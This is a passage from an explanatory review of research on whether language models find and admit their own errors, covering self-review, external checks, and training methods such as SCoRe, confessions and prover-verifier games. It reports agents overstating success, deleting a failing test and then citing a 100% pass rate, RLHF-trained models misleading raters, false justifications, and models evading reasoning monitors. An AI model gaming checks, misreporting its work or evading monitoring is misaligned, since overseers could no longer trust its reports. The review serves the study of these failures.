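For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered the estimates by 12 points for patches that failed and 11 for patches that worked, so it reduced the model's confidence without making it better at telling the two apart. A standard statistical adjustment to the original estimates corrected the overconfidence much better. Estimates fell more for failing patches than for working ones with Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). This suggests that these models did detect bugs, but with 100 problems neither difference was statistically significant.

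Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs clearly helped in one case, a failed patch for the Open Library website. The patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields the site requests. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked consistent with the rest of the code and gave the patch an 85% chance of succeeding. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

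Estimates made before the work tended to rank the problems better than ordinary reviews did, despite using less information. Again, the differences could be chance. One possible reason is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. Before one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, an agent gave a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of an exact name the code would need. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

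Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. It fell by about as much on tasks where Claude succeeded as on those where it failed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate. It suggests using the confidence scores to rank answers rather than treating them as probabilities.

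Asking a model to find bugs in a patch is less risky here than telling it to find problems with a quiz answer and then answer again, because a mistaken doubt lowers the model's confidence estimate without changing the patch. A developer could use these estimates to choose which patches people should inspect first, although an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64 would make that order only slightly better than random.

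### Being told where the error is

A model that knows which step is wrong only has to correct the error, not find it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly on where it was.

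The models had trouble finding that step. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the mistake or correctly said there was none only 52.9% of the time. Asking about each step separately caught more mistakes but also led models to report more mistakes in flawless solutions.

To test correction, the researchers kept everything before the marked step and discarded the rest. PaLM 2 then rewrote the step, with up to eight attempts to produce a different one, and completed the solution. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so most of the benefit came from knowing where the error was.

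A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still reach the right answer, so correcting the mistake can make the answer wrong. One solution left "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list but put it back in the final list, which was correctly sorted. Across the five tasks, restarting from the true location of the mistake made up to 11% of right answers wrong. At the rates at which restarting fixed wrong answers and broke right ones on the shuffled-objects task, a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%.

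A user rarely knows where the error is, so researchers have looked for signs of it inside the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, adds three-digit numbers. They used sums with known answers to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The best probes predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the first digit the model was about to write would be wrong. Other probes could often recover the correct digit even when the model wrote a different one.

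The model's activity thus contained at least partial information about the right answer, but telling the model that something was wrong usually didn't get it to use that information. On word problems, a probe flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right. After each one, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. The best messages led the model to correct 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%), and all 22 right steps stayed correct.

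Stronger language didn't help. A message saying that the step was definitely wrong corrected 9.0%, and a more detailed one corrected 6.2%.

The difference from the PaLM 2 result is probably partly due to what was in each model's context. Tyen and colleagues removed the wrong step and sought a different one, whereas Sun and colleagues left the wrong sum in place and added a warning after it. Models tend to repeat an answer that is already in the text. But Gemma 2 2B is also much smaller than PaLM 2, and the tasks and measures differed, so the two studies don't isolate the effect of removing the step. Running both methods on the same model would isolate that effect.

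*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to find the first error in students' maths solutions. The models struggled even when given a reference solution, but did markedly better with a corrected version of the student's own work. A reference solution may use a different method, so a line that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong, whereas the first line that differs from the corrected version is likely to be the error.

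### What tests, documents and other models add

Running code gives a model new information about what a program does. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave a function's range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. Calling the function 20 times would have produced a 10 or an 11 with a probability of about 99%. Rereading can't provide this evidence, because the model would have to predict the output with the same reasoning that went wrong.

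Kamoi and colleagues concluded from their survey that self-correction works well when reliable external feedback is available. Their examples include code interpreters, search engines and proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs.

Stechly and colleagues showed how much a reliable check helps by replacing GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers with those of a program that is always right. They also varied how much feedback the program gave GPT-4. In one condition, GPT-4 received no feedback. It answered the original question up to 15 times, and the program accepted the first correct answer.

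| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Most of the gain came from having many attempts and a program that recognised a correct one. Without the program, taking the most common of 15 answers was hardly more accurate than a single answer on any task. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference. That fits the results on three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%.

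A program that encodes all the rules of a puzzle is an unusually good checker. Real software tests cover only some of what a program should do, and agents often write the tests themselves. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that in most of the agent's failures, its code passed its own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. If an agent misreads a requirement, it can build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, and running the tests will show only that the two match.

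*FeatureArc* (2026) found that a pass on an agent's own tests can be weak evidence that its code works. Coding agents added features to software in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. When an agent's own final tests passed, the new feature passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, and only 24.5% of the time after a stage that had failed. Because some stages are harder than others, the researchers also compared attempts at the same stage. The hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's own tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed.

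Agents also draw broader conclusions than their tests support. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstatements of success made up 235 of the unfaithful claims, or 69.3%. One agent rebuilt a plugin and started it with a stand-in for its host application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it should start normally, although the agent had never tried it with the real application.

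Some mistakes produce no error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on administrative work in business software. The software rejected malformed instructions, which alerted the agent to those mistakes at once, but accepted well-formed instructions that broke company policy. In one task, the agent decided without evidence that damaged LED boards belonged in a fridge, and wrote working code based on that assumption. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

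Documents can help when a model doesn't know the relevant fact. Chain-of-Verification raised Llama 65B's score on biographies to 71.4%, above the 61.6% scored by Perplexity AI, a service that searches the web before answering. But Perplexity AI did better on very rare facts. If a model has never learned where an obscure person was born, asking it that question separately won't produce the birthplace, but a search might. The two systems used different models, so the scores don't measure the effect of searching alone.

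Outside evidence can also be false. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites while agents were using them. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase and received a forged success message. It declared the job finished without checking the order's status, which would have shown otherwise. Four of the six agents that worked from the text of web pages declared completion in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had also failed.

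### Why a second model may add little

A second model's approval is worth less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Let A₁ and A₂ stand for approval by the first and second reviewer. The strength of the combined evidence is

likelihood ratio = [P(A₁ | right) / P(A₁ | wrong)] × [P(A₂ | right, A₁) / P(A₂ | wrong, A₁)]

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the first reviewer approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval raises the chance to 84%. If the second reviewer has the same rates and errs independently, its approval raises the chance to 92%. But suppose the two share many misconceptions, so that the second approves 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones that the first has approved. Its approval raises the chance only from 84% to about 85%.

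Kaddour and colleagues found that different models can be overoptimistic about the same tasks. In 87% of cases, GPT, Gemini and Claude agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When prompted to look for problems, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. These are forecasts of task success, so they don't directly show how often different models overlook the same bug.

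The researchers also had GPT and Gemini review 25 of each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Neither model was better at telling working patches from failing ones when the other had written them. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that using a different model as the reviewer is enough to expose errors.

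Running the same model again is an even less independent check. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran each coding task five times per model and found cases where all five runs returned the same wrong patch. A developer who took agreement between runs as confirmation would be most confident in those cases.

A reviewer adds more if it has something the first model lacked, such as access to the running program or a different source document. If it only rereads the same text, it has to rely on knowledge the first model didn't have.

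### Explaining away a failed test

When a test fails, the code may be faulty, the test may be faulty, or something unrelated may have broken. The agent has to decide which, so it again faces the problem of judging its own work. *TDD-Agent* describes how an agent may discard a valid test to keep its faulty code, or change correct code to pass an incorrect test.

An agent may be right to dismiss a failed test. In *FeatureArc*'s same-stage comparison, nearly half of the attempts that ended with the agent's own tests failing still passed the hidden tests for the new feature. But if an agent dismissed every failure, readers couldn't learn from it which ones matter.

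*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes an agent that explained away a real fault while testing a countdown timer on a web page. The screenshot showed two digits stacked in each space meant for one, and the agent found about twice as many digits in the page's contents as there should have been. It decided it had caught the timer in the middle of a flip animation. It confirmed that an animation was running, took this as proof that the timer worked, and reported no bugs.

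The agent's follow-up check couldn't have exposed the error, because a broken timer and a working one would both have shown an animation. Waiting for the animation to stop and counting the digits again would have shown whether the timer was broken. Outside evidence helps only if the model chooses a check whose result depends on whether its explanation is true.

An agent with permission to edit the tests can also remove the evidence. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports that one agent, after several failed attempts to repair a test, deleted it from the set. In its final report, the agent gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. The figure was accurate, but a reader could have discovered the deletion only by comparing those tests with the original list.

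## Training models to find and admit their mistakes

Training changes a model's default behavior, while prompts and outside evidence help with one answer at a time. Training can make the model better at exposing its errors or at defending them, depending on which behavior is rewarded.

### Rewards for answers that look right

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This makes the answers more accurate only to the extent that raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When raters can't, a convincing defence of an error gets as high a rating as a convincing explanation of a right answer.

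*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

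People then judged the models' answers, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They approved more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
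| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Suppose people accept 80% of right answers both before and after training. In the first row, the likelihood ratio of their approval would fall from 1.95 to 1.23, so approval would become much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so readers lost a clue that the answer was wrong, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

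These results are now disputed. In April 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, and could explain much of the evidence. When they reran one experiment without the bugs, they found no support for the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. How strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF remains an open question, and the percentages in the table are poor evidence on it.

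Later experiments show more directly that rewarding models for wrong answers can lead them to give false explanations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of admitting that they had used the hints.

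Exame also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether written reasoning helps a reviewer. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Persuasive reasoning may have caused the difference, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain it or give the number of cases.

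Having a model rate its own output doesn't solve the problem. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study in which all six models tested favoured their own output, increasingly so with each round of revision. Revision often made the text easier to understand but often didn't improve the answers.

### Rewarding improvement between two attempts

When the right answer is known, developers can reward correctness directly, without raters. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used known answers to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to re-check its work.

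The researchers began by having the model attempt maths problems twice, then trained it to imitate the cases where the second attempt corrected the first. In another version, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method, on 500 test problems. The correction and damage rates are calculated from the paper's figures.

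| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pairs and right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
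| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In the successful corrections, the first answer was always wrong, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. It then changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. After right answers were added to the paired examples, re-checking no longer fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why imitation failed. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and those the trained model makes. As the model trained on the pairs, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in programming, training on pairs raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when it re-checked its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

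The other reason is what they call behaviour collapse. A model can do equally well on the training problems by correcting its first answer or by giving the best first answer it can and leaving it alone. Nothing in the examples favours correction, and leaving the answer alone is easier to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer led to the same behaviour.

SCoRe trains the model in two stages to avoid this. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore can't raise its reward by improving its first answers, and has to improve the second ones. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement:

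bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which retrained SCoRe for comparison with other methods, used an α of 10. With that value, the rewards for the two answers and the bonus add up as follows:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 |
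| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one receives more reward than two right ones, so in principle a model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened in the original experiment, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%.

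Re-checking lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4. Most of that difference came from spoiling fewer right answers. Out of 500 problems, the original model fixed 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while the SCoRe model fixed 29 and spoiled 7. The SCoRe model fixed a larger share of its wrong answers and spoiled a smaller share of its right ones, so it had become better at telling them apart, not just less likely to revise. At these rates, re-checking would still lower accuracy if more than about 86% of the first answers were right.

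SCoRe also beat voting with the same number of responses, which many earlier methods had failed to do. With 32 responses per problem, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 first answers and 16 corrections, then voting, raised it by 10.5 points.

However, SCoRe rewards only right answers, so a model can earn the full reward without admitting a mistake. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It correctly calculated the product as 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and got the right answer, 3, but it never mentioned that its first answer was wrong.

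### Learning which criticism to accept

SCoRe always gives the model the same warning that there might be an error. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on specific criticisms, some of which were false.

In the game, a model solves a maths problem and a critic responds. If the solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the solution is right, a misleading critic makes up a mistake. The solver doesn't know which critic it is facing, so it has to check the criticism against its own reasoning. If half of its solutions are right, it wins only those games by ignoring all criticism, and can win only the others by always giving in.

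The solver wins by keeping a right answer or correcting a wrong one, and earns a larger reward if it was right from the start. The helpful critic wins if the solver corrects its answer, and the misleading critic wins if the solver abandons a right one. After each round, the researchers trained all three roles on successful examples. They kept a false criticism for training only if it misled the solver in more than three quarters of attempts, so the solver faced more convincing criticism in the next round.

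Wang and colleagues tested error detection by showing Llama 3.1 8B single steps from its solutions to problems it could usually solve. Half of the steps were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The game raised the model's accuracy from 64.4% to 69.3% on school maths (GSM8K) and from 55.4% to 67.5% on harder problems (MATH500). The original model could usually solve the harder problems, but it was barely better than chance at judging steps in them.

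The researchers also trained the model to re-check its answers, with and without the game beforehand. Re-checking lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.5 points without the game and raised it by 0.7 points with it. The game cut the damage rate on GSM8K by more than half but left the correction rate almost unchanged. On MATH500, the game increased the gain from re-checking only from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

The solver needed both critics. On MATH500, re-checking lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points after training with only the misleading critic and by 0.5 points with only the helpful one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver trained with a single critic learns either to dismiss criticism or to depend on it. On GSM8K, though, both versions did slightly better than the model that hadn't played the game.

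Even after two rounds, the solver often gave in to false criticism. At best, against a misleading critic with less training, it resisted in only 56.3% of games. The game also requires known answers, because they determine which critic responds, so it is easiest to use for subjects such as maths, where a program can check the answer.

### A separate reward for admitting mistakes

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that trains models to write a "confession" after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the task, and that the trained models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour.

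Rewarding confessions separately from the task matters because a model that loses reward by confessing will learn not to confess. Suppose a model earns 10 points for a program that passes its tests by cheating. If the model loses those points when it confesses, it scores higher by staying silent. Letting it keep the points and earn more for an accurate confession makes honesty the higher-scoring choice, but does nothing to discourage the cheating, so developers would need to address that in some other way.

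Confessions are better suited to revealing shortcuts that a model can recognize it took than mistakes it hasn't detected. If a model calculates that 5 × 16 is 96 and doesn't detect the error, it can honestly report that it found no mistakes, and its report may look just like one about a correct solution.

Other researchers have trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. *Split Personality Training* describes one such project, in which the models also became more likely to admit to hidden goals in later tests. Its own method uses a small set of extra parameters for honest reporting and switches them off while the model writes its main answer. Developers can then make the reporting as cautious as they like without affecting the main answer. With confessions, the same parameters produce both the report and the answer, so training for honesty could in theory make the model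 worse at its task.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalizing a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut would punish confessions instead of rewarding them. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it.

Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them, and after training with such a penalty it takes 90 and mentions 40. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 20 to 50, making the model's reasoning a worse guide to what it was doing. Someone who counted only the mentions would think the problem had halved.

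Google uses automated monitors to check its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz writes that Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a reason to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

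### Unnoticed and undisclosed errors

When a model doesn't mention an error, it may have missed the error or it may have noticed and kept quiet. Leaving aside lucky admissions, the chance that it admits an error is a product:

P(admits error) = P(notices error) × P(admits error | noticed)

Suppose two models each admit 40% of their errors. The first detects only 40% and admits them all, while the second detects every error but admits only 40%. Rewarding honesty would achieve little for the first model, which needs to get better at finding errors, but it could help the second a great deal.

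Asking the model about the error in a new session doesn't fully settle which case applies. GPT-4 could reject its own false factorization that way, but it may not have noticed the error while writing. Reading the model's internal activity hasn't settled it either. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that had almost perfectly detected bad behaviour deliberately planted in another model, but it did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own model. The model may not have represented the programs as wrong, or the classifier may have been measuring the wrong signal.

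Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how training that rewards only success affects whether models admit failure. In the main task, a model had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. They started with a small Qwen model that had learned from examples to report failed attempts, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions. They ran this training 20 times, changing only the random seed.

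The resulting models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. When they didn't admit a failure, they either ended without comment or falsely claimed success. Even when the researchers only split the same calculations into different batches, which changes nothing but rounding, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%.

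Rewarding only success can also discourage admissions. An admission of failure appears only in a failed attempt, and the training tends to make everything in a failed attempt less likely, including the admission. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admissions from this effect in three small trials, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points. But the effect can't explain why the models differed so much. Across the 20 runs, the average admission rate fell only slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%, and the rate rose in half of the runs.

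The researchers also looked for where admissions failed. On the number task, the models almost always reached a place in the text where an admission could begin, but many didn't write one. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent and consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not make them any more consistent, which suggests that more evidence of failure isn't always enough to get a model to admit it. On a grid puzzle, by contrast, the models rarely checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training. Feng and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether a model that didn't admit an error had recognised it.

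One partial remedy was to penalize the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In the small Qwen model, this cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, but the average stayed about the same and the model solved fewer problems. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings fell from 21% to 2%.

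These experiments used puzzles and fairly small models. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show such large differences between runs. The admission rate also does not count cases where a model says its correct answer was wrong.

Feng and colleagues agree that rewarding a model directly for admitting mistakes can work, but only if the model still admits some. In their programming experiments, a direct reward increased admissions that had become rare, but it couldn't bring them back once the model had stopped producing them, because there was nothing left to reward.

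## Whether explaining to a less capable reader brings errors out

A common suggestion is to ask a model to explain its answer in a way a beginner could follow. *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who took his failure to explain a topic at freshman level as a sign that physicists didn't really understand it.

A less capable reader could help expose an error in three ways. The model may write out steps it would otherwise skip, so someone can check them. The reader may ask a question or make a mistake that tells the model something new. And an experimenter can test whether the reader can use the explanation. An imaginary reader can help only by making the model write out more steps, because it can't ask questions or take a test.

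### Explaining code line by line

Any benefit of rubber duck debugging comes from the explaining, since the duck can't reply. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried the method on language models in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. One task was to turn a question into a database query, with no tests to show whether the query was right. The model first worked out what kind of result the question called for. The system ran the query, and the model explained each clause while shown up to two rows of the results. The model then compared its explanation with the question, decided whether the query was correct, and rewrote it if not. The prompt included worked examples of these steps.

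One question was which countries have both English and French as official languages. The model's query found countries where both languages are spoken, official or not. Its explanation described the result as countries with both English and French "as languages". When the model compared this with the question, it added the missing condition that the languages be official.

The table shows the share of correct queries, with and without the explanation step.

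| Model | First query | Re-check without explaining | Re-check with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.3% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| StarCoder | 64.7% | 64.9% | 64.9% |

Explaining the query helped Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, but made almost no difference to the other models. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training made it worse at following worked examples.

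The rows of results also gave the models a little outside information. On a set of short Python problems, the researchers withheld such information by not running the code. Re-checking without an explanation lowered Codex's accuracy from 61.4% to 57.6%, while re-checking with an explanation raised it from 61.4% to 64.4%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.0% whether or not it explained its program. Explaining code can therefore help a model find its errors without test results, but explaining helped only one of these models, and all of them are now very old.

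Asking a model for an explanation can also raise its accuracy without making it less likely to be misled by a red herring. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy from 49% to 56%. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the drop was about the same whether or not the models were asked to explain.

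### Changing only the stated audience

To find out whether the audience matters, a researcher could ask a model to explain the same wrong answers to a beginner and to an expert, then count how often each set of explanations exposed the error. They would also need to include right answers, in case the model retracted more of those for one audience. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so asking a model to explain its answer as if to a child is untested as a way of finding errors.

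Some research shows that simpler explanations can help the reader. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explanations of grammar rules before they judged sentences. The versions for beginners offered practical tests, while those for experts used terms such as "selectional restrictions". The models scored an average of 1.9 percentage points higher with the beginners' versions. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) found that explanations tailored to a particular weaker model improved that model's performance. Neither result shows that writing such explanations makes a model more likely to find its own mistakes.

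Naming a different audience gives the model no new information about whether its answer is right, and the explanation still comes after the answer. But it could help if it leads the model to break the faulty step into smaller ones. A model explaining the pencil problem to a child might split 5 × 16 into 5 × 10 and 5 × 6, add 50 and 30, and get 80 instead of 96. It might then point out the mistake or change the number without comment.

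### Testing a solution on a student

Ning and colleagues replaced the imaginary reader with a second model, the student. In their method, learning by teaching, a teacher model writes 256 solutions to a maths problem. The student is given one of these as a worked example and attempts three versions of the problem with different numbers, three times each. The solution's score is the share of those nine attempts that the student gets right.

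The system then adds up the scores of all the solutions that reached the same answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total:

total for answer A = sum of s over all solutions that give A

Ordinary voting is the same calculation with every s set to 1. Suppose 150 of the 256 solutions give a wrong answer and 106 give the right one. Voting would choose the wrong answer. But if students score 20% on average after reading the wrong solutions and 60% after reading the right ones, the totals are 30 and 63.6, so the right answer wins.

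Ning and colleagues tested this on 181 competition maths problems.

| Teacher | Student | One answer | Voting | Student scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 87.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 87.8% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 70.2% | 81.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 45.9% | 64.6% | 82.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | 19.9% | 40.9% | 53.6% |

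The student doesn't have to be less capable than the teacher. The largest gain over voting came when Llama 3 8B taught itself, and Mistral 7B gained from teaching a stronger model. Weaker teachers had more errors to remove, so the gains don't show which student is best.

The method needs outside information, namely the answers to the student's test problems. The problems must also be very similar to the original. When the researchers instead used the nearest matches from a general set of problems, the method helped only where the matches were close.

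Student scores measure a solution's method better than its arithmetic. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem has the right steps but contains the error 5 × 16 = 96. A student who follows it for 7 boxes of 12 pencils will probably multiply correctly and get full marks, so the score won't reveal the slip. Voting might reveal it, because other attempts are unlikely to repeat it. Similarly, Ning and colleagues noticed that students who copied a program with faulty logic failed their own programming problems, which exposed the fault, but slips such as a missing import needed a separate debugging step.

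A student can also succeed by copying the answer, which is why the test problems need different numbers. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning on AIME competition problems and had them answer immediately. On problems that both models ended up getting right, 94.5% of the weaker models' first right answers came only after the reasoning had stated the answer. A reader who copies would presumably copy a wrong answer too. When the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1% of their first right answers came before the reasoning had stated the answer, so they were using the partial work.

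Students' mistakes can also give the teacher new information. In another experiment by Ning and colleagues, Llama 3 70B wrote eight examples of how to identify false political statements. Students used the examples to judge other statements, and the teacher then read the cases they got wrong, considered how its examples had misled them and revised the examples. The researchers measured the teacher's own F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. After five rounds, it was 64.0 when the teacher was the only student and 67.1 when two smaller models were students too. The gap had been less than one point a round earlier, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

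The researchers suspect that other models help because they make a wider variety of mistakes. But the teacher used known labels to identify the mistaken judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reader without the answers could help. Such a reader might still help by asking "How did you get 96?", since Tyen and colleagues found that models correct errors much better when given the error's location. But asking the same question about a correct step might lead the model to abandon it.

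### Training solutions that a small model can check

Developers can also use a less capable reader during training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. When they first rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

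In a prover–verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a small model (the verifier) scores how likely each one is to be right. The prover should write convincing solutions, with right answers in its "helpful" role and wrong answers in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and earlier rounds, then use reinforcement learning to train the prover against that verifier.

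Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the problem. The reward is

- v, if v is positive and the answer suits the role
- −v, if v is positive and the answer doesn't suit the role
- −1, if v is zero or negative

A helpful prover that writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer therefore loses more the more convincing it is.

The game is designed to achieve completeness and soundness, though in practice training can only approach them. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

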